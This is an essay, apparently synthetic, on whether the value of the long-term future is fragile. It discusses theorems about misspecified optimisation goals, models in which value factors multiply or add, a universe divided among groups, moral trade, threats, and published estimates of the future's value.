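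Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because the human need for constant novelty is a quirk of evolution. An efficient agent would explore only until further exploration stopped being worthwhile, and would then repeat the best thing it had found.

Only someone who already thinks that variety matters will take the boredom example as evidence that value is fragile. For a hedonist with a linear view, one perfect experience repeated across the universe is the best feasible future, so the mind without boredom has made no mistake.

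In her reply, *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace accepts that nobody is likely to specify human values exactly, but doubts that a small error would eliminate everything of value. In the standard illustrations, someone describes the good but forgets an entire component, such as consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system trained on many faces would make subtler errors, and its faces would usually look like faces. Similarly, a system that had learned what human flourishing looks like in many situations might come much closer to human values than a hand-written list would. Even a hand-written list might be close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it.

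Grace also points out that the argument assumes an AI gains control suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can keep modifying them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain power. Companies and political systems already pursue goals that are not quite what people want, and laws and social pressure counteract this. Grace thinks that even if the errors eventually became permanent, we might recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one.

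That last point doesn't settle how efficient such a future would be, because on a linear view even a wondrous utopia can be worth almost nothing compared with the best future. A commenter on the post also identifies a weakness in the face analogy. Generating a typical face from a learned model is much easier than finding the image that scores highest under the model. A strong optimiser looks for the highest score, so it will exploit whatever errors the model contains.

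Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues prove a version of this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). They represent possible worlds as points in a bounded space and let an agent's values differ noticeably from the true values only in a tiny part of it. However tiny that part is, some set of values meets this condition and still leads to the worst possible world. They construct one by copying the true values and adding a thin spike at the worst point, so that the agent values that point most. An unlimited optimiser will choose it, though a weak one would probably never find it.

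Cross and colleagues admit that their spike is not very natural, and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be good ones. Their result leaves Grace's main question open because it shows that a disastrous near miss always exists, but not that anyone is likely to end up with it. To estimate that probability, we would need to know how agents acquire their goals.

### When a goal leaves something out

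A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) covers Yudkowsky's cases, in which one component is missing altogether. The paper describes the world by L attributes that people care about, and value, U, rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which combinations s are feasible, and more of any attribute leaves less room for the others. An agent receives a goal that includes only J of the attributes, with J < L, and pursues it as far as possible.

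If this process settles down, every attribute omitted from the agent's goal ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that its goal includes.

The main theorem gives the condition under which optimising an incomplete goal is always disastrous. Suppose that for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Then optimising any incomplete goal eventually brings value down to u or below, however low u is, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, the guarantee fails for at least some incomplete goals. The condition holds, for example, if value and resource use both add up across attributes, each attribute has a minimum resource cost per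 unit, and the value gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

The loss from omitting attributes from a goal depends heavily on how far those attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community wellbeing. Value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the goal includes only revenue and engagement, with equal weight, and no attribute can fall below zero. The agent then produces about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, or 71% of the best. In a similar example with a hundred attributes, omitting one would reduce total value by only half a percent. But if attributes could fall below zero, and lowering community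 wellbeing to −20 allowed even slightly more advertising revenue, the agent would lower it, and total value would be negative.

Leaving beauty out of a goal might therefore be less dangerous than leaving out workers' feelings. Ignoring ugliness, beauty can at worst be absent, whereas workers' lives can become agonising. The theorem also assumes that reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources. This is false if the attribute is useful for the goal, as understanding would be for a civilisation still trying to discover how to produce bliss. Such an attribute is protected for as long as it is useful.

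Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. An agent could hold every attribute that its goal doesn't mention at its present level, so that any progress toward the goal is a real gain. Or people could keep updating the goal, each time mentioning the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. This works only if the agent doesn't needlessly destroy resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the goal. Neither remedy alone is guaranteed to reach the best feasible state, but a combination is if returns diminish smoothly. In the combination, the agent trades off only the most and least valuable attributes at the margin at each step and holds the rest fixed.

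Both remedies depend on people who know what matters, even if they can't write it all down at once. A civilisation that has sincerely adopted the wrong theory of wellbeing may have nobody in charge who would notice the error, even if they reviewed its goal regularly.

### When a goal weighs things wrongly

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) also asks when maximising a stand-in for true value does harm. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth finds the theorem insightful but objects that it covers only goals that leave something out. A goal might instead include everything in simplified form.

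Cross and colleagues therefore study goals that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. An optimiser with such a goal will at least reach the *Pareto frontier*, where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. A goal of this kind can lead to an outcome with a value of η or less exactly when some point on the frontier has such a value. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. If it trades them off at the wrong rate, it serves as many meals as it can and gives up on satisfaction entirely.

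Again, the theorem shows only that a bad goal exists. A simple case suggests how wrong the weights have to be for a goal to be bad. Suppose a civilisation divides its resources between bliss and wisdom, and an equal split is best. Let x be the share that goes to bliss. In the middle column of the table, value is 4x(1 − x), which multiplies the two shares. In the last column, value is (√x + √(1 − x)) / √2, which adds them with diminishing returns.

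| Share given to bliss | Value if the two goods multiply | Value if they add |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.71 |

Moderately wrong weights reduce value only slightly in either case. Even if the goods multiply, the civilisation stays out of the near-zero band as long as it devotes about a quarter of one percent of its resources to wisdom. This supports Grace's distinction between getting a value somewhat wrong and forgetting it.

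In some cases, though, a small error in the weights loses all the value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an agent that slightly overvalues a means to its goal. Each visit to the real goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent must then wait a long time before it can return. Suppose the agent wrongly assigns M/20 to each period it spends at an intermediate stage that is useful only for reaching the goal. If a full cycle takes 1,000 periods, pursuing the real goal yields about M/1,000 per period. Staying at the intermediate stage seems to yield fifty times as much, so the agent stays there forever and achieves nothing. If the cycle took only ten periods, the same error would do no harm. A civilisation that came to like accumulating resources for their own sake could go wrong in the same way if using them well meant starting again from nothing.

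Cross and colleagues suggest building agents that don't optimise so hard. A *quantilizer*, for example, picks at random from the top few percent of options instead of taking the best. This makes it unlikely to hit a thin spike, but if value is heavy-tailed, it also gives up most of the value it could have achieved. With the lognormal distribution used above, a typical option from the top 1% is worth only about 1% of the best in a million, even if the agent's goal is perfect. A maximiser whose goal had a correlation of 0.7 with true value would typically do about five times better than this quantilizer.

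### Do the factors multiply?

Whether value is fragile in Yudkowsky's sense depends largely on how its components combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, described earlier, multiplies five independent factors between 0 and 1. Only about 1.5% of draws reach half the 99.9th-percentile value, which stands in for the best feasible future. If we average the factors instead, about 69% do. The table also includes a third rule, the fifth root of the product.

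| | Product | Fifth root of the product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Draws that reach half of the 99.9th percentile | 1.5% | 41% | 69% |
| Draws below 1% of the 99.9th percentile | 38% | almost none | almost none |

If the best feasible future is defined as the 99.99th percentile, the usual standard, about 0.62% of draws are mostly-great when the factors are multiplied, compared with 62% when they are averaged. Even with multiplication, most draws are not near zero, so the model better supports the claim that mostly-great futures are rare than the claim that typical ones are worthless.

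The fifth root ranks any two futures exactly as the product does, and it is also zero whenever one factor is zero. Yet 27 times as many draws reach half of the best value under the fifth root as under the product. So for such draws to be as rare as they are under the product, value must rise very steeply when all the factors improve together, in addition to a great future needing every factor. Doubling all five factors multiplies the product by 32 but only doubles its fifth root.

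Because gambles define the scale of value, people can use them to test which rule they accept. One test compares a guaranteed future in which every factor is at one half with a gamble between extinction and a future in which every factor is perfect. Under multiplication, the gamble is better if the chance of perfection is above 1 in 32, or about 3%. Under either of the other rules, that chance has to be above 50%. Anyone who would turn down a 10% chance of perfection to keep the guaranteed future has rejected plain multiplication.

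Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons for multiplying the factors that determine the future's value. Their best example is total utilitarianism, which multiplies the number of lives by their length and their quality at each moment, as long as longer lives don't bring diminishing returns. On this view, an enormous civilisation is worth practically nothing if it contains the wrong kind of beings.

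The case is weaker for goods like happiness, autonomy and diversity. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a future of happy, free clones, or of happy, varied drones engineered for their roles, could fall far short of the ideal. Most people would probably agree. But under multiplication, a future with no diversity would be no better than extinction, and few people would say that about a galaxy of happy, free clones. If a low score on one factor could at most halve the value of everything else, each factor would range from 0.5 to 1, and the average product would rise from 0.03 to 0.24.

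They also compare the future to a person's life. Someone who has everything except relief from chronic pain or severe depression may be closer to the median life than to the best ones. This shows that one flaw can greatly reduce a life's value, but adding the factors could explain that equally well if pain counts for a lot. The two rules differ on how much other improvements would help such a person. Under multiplication, a new friendship is worth less to someone in severe pain than to someone in good health, and if pain reduced its factor to zero, the friendship would be worth nothing. That seems wrong for many people in pain, for whom friends matter more than ever, though severe depression can remove the value of almost everything else.

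The last comparison is with wealth, whose distribution is roughly lognormal, as it would be if wealth were the product of many factors. But this is evidence about how people become rich, not about how the components of a good future combine.

Even if the factors multiply, they may not be independent. If all five always rose and fell together, about 13% of draws would reach half of the 99.9th percentile, more than eight times as many as when they vary separately. On the other hand, five factors may be too few. Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more ways to go wrong, such as banning the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, as most countries ban most recreational drugs today.

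A civilisation that aims hard at something close to the good might bring four of the five factors close to 1 and neglect the fifth, so it isn't a random draw either. If the neglected factor were left to chance, the product would reach 0.5 about half the time. With two neglected factors, it would do so about 15% of the time. But if Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are right, strong optimisation drives a neglected factor to its minimum wherever that frees resources for the others. If that minimum is zero, a civilisation with four perfect factors and one at its minimum has a value of 0 when the factors are multiplied and 0.8 when they are averaged.

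## A divided universe in which a minority aims at the good

In most of the futures so far, a civilisation used all its resources in much the same way. But several groups may settle space, and one of them may use its territory superbly while the others waste theirs. Suppose a group that optimises for the good controls a share s of the reachable resources and uses it at full efficiency, while everyone else uses the rest at an efficiency of e. On a linear view, the earlier formula for a future with some altruists then becomes

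V = s + (1 − s) × e.

If the minority's share, s, is 10% and efficiency elsewhere, e, is 0.1%, then V is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.1009. This is about ten times the near-zero threshold but about a fifth of the threshold for a mostly-great future. The minority produces more than 99% of the value. When efficiency elsewhere is this low, V is practically equal to s, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

### Excellent or worthless

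Futures like this are a problem for what Forethought's 2026 paper calls *Dichotomy*, the belief that likely futures fall into two clusters, one close to worthless and one extremely good, and that nothing we do can move the future outside them. If Dichotomy were true, altruists could do little except shift probability from the bad cluster to the good one, in line with Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely scenarios vary continuously in how good they are.

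The extremity claim is that the best use of resources is over a thousand times as good as ordinary uses. This seems to support Dichotomy, because a civilisation would either find the best use or achieve almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument assumes a single choice for the whole universe. Different groups may choose differently, and one rich person may divide a fortune among pleasure, the good and a mistaken idea of the good.

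They divide the benefit of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which we waste our time and money. The action raises expected value by

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second term, which Bostrom's rule leaves out, is the gain from making the future better if catastrophe is avoided.

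The strong world government described earlier would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but the lost diversity and permanent authoritarian control would reduce all later value by 5%. If K_b is 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the government does more harm than good. Bostrom's rule would have given the right answer if the original risk had been above 5%.

In a divided universe, even modest changes can make the second term large. Suppose we have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Raising the minority's share from 10% to 11% then adds about 0.008 to expected value. To gain as much by preventing catastrophe, we would have to raise that chance to about 88%.

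One commenter objected that Dichotomy could still hold if a vast number of groups share the universe. The good and bad groups would average out, so all surviving futures would be about equally good and only survival would matter. The table assumes equal groups, each with an independent 10% chance of optimising for the good.

| Number of groups | Chance that none optimises for the good | Standard deviation of s |
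|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30 percentage points |
| 10 | 35% | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3 points |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.3 points |

If each group has a 10% chance of aiming at the good, a future with one group is worth either 0 or 1. With ten groups, its value could fall in many places between 0 and 1. With ten thousand, its value is almost certain to be about 0.1, so the commenter is right that surviving futures would cluster. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can move the clusters, and anything that raised each group's chance to 11% would move the cluster up to about 0.11.

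Other critics defend Bostrom's rule as a rule of thumb, and counterexamples cannot refute a rule of thumb unless some other rule does better. Rival governments may also find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should shape it. The arithmetic of a divided universe is not a rebuttal of this defence, because it shows how much a larger s would be worth but not that anyone knows how to increase s.

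In an older discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor gave a different argument that value is roughly binary. The contributor took the life of one happy person as the unit of value and estimated that life from Earth could produce about 10⁵⁰ units a century. The contributor had also forecast the largest economy humanity would have in the next billion years, putting much of the probability near 10⁴⁰ times today's economy, much of it below 10¹³ times, and little in between. The future would then have either nearly all of the maximum value or almost none of it.

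Another participant replied that value could span many orders of magnitude without splitting into two clusters. Its logarithm might follow a bell curve, with a median of 10¹³ times today's economy and a 95th percentile of 10⁴⁰ times. This distribution is hardly more hopeful. If 10⁴⁰ times today's economy counts as full value, about 94% of the probability falls below 1% of full value. A bigger weakness of the binary forecast is that it predicts the size of the economy and assumes that value grows in proportion, which the contributor called highly dubious. An economy of the maximum size could use its resources with any level of efficiency.

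The minority's share matters in the long run only if the division lasts. MacAskill and Assadi think it might, because a group that held a star system could probably defend it against much stronger attackers. The attackers would have to hit targets across light years, while the defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If defenders do have the advantage, the distribution of power at the time of settlement could determine s permanently. If attackers have the advantage, a minority that starts with 10% could later lose everything to a neighbour that cares only about expanding.

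### Trade between moral views

The minority may be able to increase its share by trading. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul gives up meat, a small sacrifice for him, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better. In another example, two colleagues plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a fight over gun control, but agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

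Such trades already happen between organisations and governments. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia protected parts of the Amazon. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, reports more than 140 similar swaps since then.

The gains could be far larger when groups divide the universe. Suppose a minority of total utilitarians owns 10% of everything, while the majority wants only to turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia. The majority could trade all its other galaxies for the minority's tenth of the Milky Way. The minority's share of the reachable resources would then rise from 10% to all but one part in 20 billion without the minority having to convert anybody, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

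MacAskill and Moorhouse list several differences between groups that could make trade worthwhile even in a technologically mature society. Some groups may care about our own solar system, while others are indifferent to location. Some may want goods soon, perhaps to benefit people who are already alive, and give up resources in the distant future to more patient groups. Groups may also differ in their attitudes to risk, which would matter because even an advanced civilisation may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. If there is an even chance that they have, a group that values resources linearly would gain by trading one safe galaxy for three uncertain ones, and a cautious group might be glad to take the safe one.

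The same resources can sometimes satisfy two views. Hedonists want bliss, and some objective list theorists care most about wisdom, so the two groups might agree to create people who are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such views resource-compatible. Each group may consider the other's ideal society mostly worthless and still be almost fully satisfied with the compromise.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul is really avoiding meat and that he would not have given it up anyway. Contracts and inspections can help with the first problem, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make contracts practically unbreakable. But Ord points out that contract law can't solve the second problem. For example, a group with no use for distant galaxies might claim to love them in order to raise the price.

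People may also refuse on principle to trade. Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and asked about deals in which political opponents redirect their donations to a neutral cause. Large majorities were open to such deals over party politics, and smaller majorities over abortion. People with stronger views were less willing, partly because they doubted that the other side would keep its word. Many also disliked treating their beliefs as something to buy and sell. This is discouraging for trade if the groups that most want to settle the universe also have unusually strong convictions.

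### When both sides want every galaxy

Moral trade works best when one side's wants are easily satisfied. Two groups with linear views and different best uses have much less to offer each other, since neither ever has galaxies to spare. They can still gain from a compromise use, but only a very good one. Suppose it achieves a fraction h₁ of the best efficiency on the first view and h₂ on the second, while each group's favourite use is worthless to the other. Both can gain only if

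h₁ + h₂ > 1.

If the two groups keep to their own territories, the fractions of the best future that they achieve add up to 1. Every unit of resources they switch to the compromise therefore has to produce more than 1 in total. The table shows the most that a minority with 10% of resources could achieve by its own standards if the majority lost nothing from the deal.

| Efficiency of the compromise on each view | Share of resources the groups switch to it | Value for the minority |
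|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 0.9 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 25% | 0.15 |
| 50% | none | 0.1 |

A compromise that is nearly ideal on both views gives the minority nine times as much value, but one that is only half as good as the ideal is useless. If each view's best use of resources is very specific, most compromises may achieve a thousandth of the best efficiency or less. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore doubt that two linear views would gain much from trade.

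Similar values may even make a bargain harder. In one of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but are devoted to different gods, and no act can honour both. Either could make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Two hedonists who disagree about which experience is best may be in Annie and Bob's position, even though they would agree about almost everything today.

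An exception arises if the groups need different inputs. Suppose one group wants only starlight to run computers, the other wants only rocky planets, and each starts with half of everything. By trading what they don't need, each could double the value it gets. This would not work if the first group also wanted the planets as building material.

### Threats

A group that can trade can also make threats, which, unlike ordinary trades, can leave one party worse off. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. If Bob gives in, his resources go to uses he doesn't value, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he would probably prefer a world in which Alice had never existed.

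Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of the divided universe described above. Suppose the majority uses 1% of all resources to harm what the minority cares about. If a unit of resources used this way does as much harm as the best use does good, V falls from about 0.10 to 0.09. If it does ten times that much harm, V falls to about 0.0009, and the harm cancels practically everything the minority achieved.

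Threats can also do damage even when nobody carries them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people with the right moral view would be less willing to make threats themselves, so these people could lose most of their territory to extortion. A legal system might prevent this, but groups that profit from threats might not accept one. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied the subject much. People who have studied it more may be reluctant to publish, because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

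The table summarises their view of when trade would lead to a mostly-great future.

| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If they carry out none |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling, goods and bads counted jointly | Likely, unless bads weigh heavily | Likely |
| Low ceiling, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and the future may be no better than extinction | Likely |
| Linear | Unlikely, unless other views want compatible things | Unlikely, unless other views want compatible things |

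MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend giving people with low ceilings the little they need, and trying hard to prevent threats even if this is expensive.

### How large the share might be

Trade with easily satisfied people would leave most of the universe to those with linear preferences, so s depends on how many of those people want the right thing. Forethought's rough guess is that if altruists are 1 in N of all people when the bargaining happens, they might be about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind.

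The factor of ten amounts to assuming that one person in ten has linear preferences and that all the altruists are among them. At present few people want anything on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But according to the satiation argument, great wealth would shift people's spending towards the wants that take longest to satisfy, and reflection might also lead more people to linear views. If everyone ended up with linear preferences, altruists' share of the people who have them would fall back to 1 in N.

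| Altruists among all people | Altruists among people with linear preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% |

These percentages are upper limits on s without further gains from trade, assuming that people with linear preferences have equal resources, that there are no threats, and that all the altruists agree on the right view. If only a tenth of the altruists hold that view, s is a tenth as large, and even if altruists were 1 in 20 people, they would achieve only 5% of the possible value.

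The minority might do better to bargain early than late. While other people still lack ordinary comforts, they may trade their claims to distant galaxies for a nicer life on Earth. Once they are rich enough to satisfy every want that takes limited resources, any remaining wants are linear in resources, and the minority would have to offer them much more for the same claims.

The number of people who hold power matters too. If one person in a hundred would optimise for the good, a group of ten rulers has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, while a group of a thousand almost certainly does. On a linear view, the expected share is 1% in both cases if nobody trades. But if the other rulers' wants are easily satisfied, one optimiser may be able to trade for most of the universe, so spreading power more widely could raise the expected value of the future almost tenfold. Majority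 rule could remove this advantage if the majority could ban things that only the minority wanted.

People who are only slightly altruistic might also achieve more together than alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies this idea to things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on a shared cause at a thousandth of a dollar spent on themselves. None of them would give alone. But if they all agree to give a dollar, each gets something they value at $1,000 in return. Such agreements could greatly increase the resources that go to moral ends, though they require people to want the same thing.

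### Would people agree on the good and act on it?

If nearly everyone with power came to the right view of the good and acted on it, s would be close to 100% and there would be little need for trade. Even a dictator might then create a mostly-great future. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many of their early readers believed this.

Past moral progress gives some reason for hope. Most countries have abolished slavery and extended rights to women, and even dictatorships now pretend to be democratic. But people who grew up with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. The trend may also be temporary. Liberal values may have spread because they help industrial economies grow, and this advantage could vanish once machines do all the work.

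Advanced AI could help people reason about ethics far better than they do now by correcting factual errors and contradictions, which may account for much of today's disagreement. But people would still choose what to ask it. Politicians hire advisers to help carry out their programmes, not to tell them their values are wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of reflection, this person might conclude that their partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, but few people would want to act on that conclusion now.

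Their main argument is a dilemma. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people would not want to act on it. They might learn it and not care, or, if believing something is right automatically makes people want to do it, they might avoid learning it. If there is no objective truth, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values and reflect in different ways to reach the same moral views. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best.

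The first half of the dilemma depends on the truth being strange. If it were close to what people already care about, they would have much less reason to avoid it. One might reply to the second half that people who want to do good, whatever it turns out to be, should treat one another's opinions as evidence, and theorems about rational agreement suggest that pooling evidence would bring their beliefs together. But those theorems assume that everyone starts with the same prior probabilities, and people who disagree about ethics may not. Even if their beliefs did converge, they could converge on the wrong view.

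The dilemma gives good reason to doubt that nearly everyone will converge, but less reason to doubt that some people will. MacAskill and Moorhouse think partial convergence followed by trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of why someone who expects no convergence at all may be wrong to seek as much power as possible for themselves. Suppose that someone with a billionth of the world's power increases it a hundredfold, and that this raises the value of the future, by their own standards, from one part in a hundred million to one part in a million. Now suppose instead that many people would converge, that the chance of survival is 80%, and that the future would be worth 10% if we survive. Raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand would then do as much good as the hundredfold gain in power, and MacAskill and Moorhouse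 think a lifetime's work could raise it by more.

### How much the future is worth if we survive

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments for partial convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after further analysis. If people outside the minority achieve almost nothing and the rule of ten holds, that range corresponds to between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 people being altruists with the right view.

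Christiano had earlier made a similar guess, that a bargain among humanity's long-term interests would reduce the value achieved by a factor of perhaps 10 and probably not 1,000. This guess depends on his expectation that people's values would become fairly similar after reflection.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt), Greenblatt expects the future to achieve 10% or 20% of the possible value if humans stay in control of AI and remain basically sane, and if countries about as democratic as France control most cosmic resources. Greenblatt thinks people would lose much of the rest because they wouldn't try very hard to work out what to do with their resources, and some of it because they would disagree even after careful reflection.

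| | Estimate | Conditions | What counts as full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 5–10% | Survival | A best feasible future |
| Christiano | Perhaps 10%, probably above 0.1% | A successful bargain over long-term interests | A future shaped by Christiano's values |
| Greenblatt | 10–20% | Lasting human control, broad democracy and basic sanity | What Greenblatt would choose after careful thought and advice |

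The estimates are not independent, because their authors belong to overlapping circles and draw on some of the same arguments. They also measure slightly different things, since Greenblatt gives zero value to a future run by an AI with an arbitrary goal, while MacAskill gives zero to extinction. Greenblatt's estimate could be higher than MacAskill's because it rests on more favourable assumptions.

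Greenblatt and MacAskill also seem to disagree about how much reflection would help. If people lose most of the future's value through carelessness, persuading them to think harder could preserve much more of it. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, careful thought may lead people to different conclusions, and a fair system of trade might do more good than persuasion.

If the chance of survival is 80%, all three estimates imply that there is far more to gain from improving the surviving future than from making survival more likely. The earlier ratio of 36 to 1 between these gains assumed a value of 10%. The ratio would be about 400 to 1 at 1%, MacAskill's former upper limit, and 16 to 1 at 20%.

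MacAskill's figure is an average, so we can't tell from it whether the future is likely to be divided. An expected value of 10% could mean a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of a worthless one, or a universe in which a tenth of the resources are certain to be put to their best use. On a linear view, the two are equally good. But in the first case an altruist should try to make the right group more likely to win, while in the second they can do as much good by moving another 1% of galaxies to people who will use them well.
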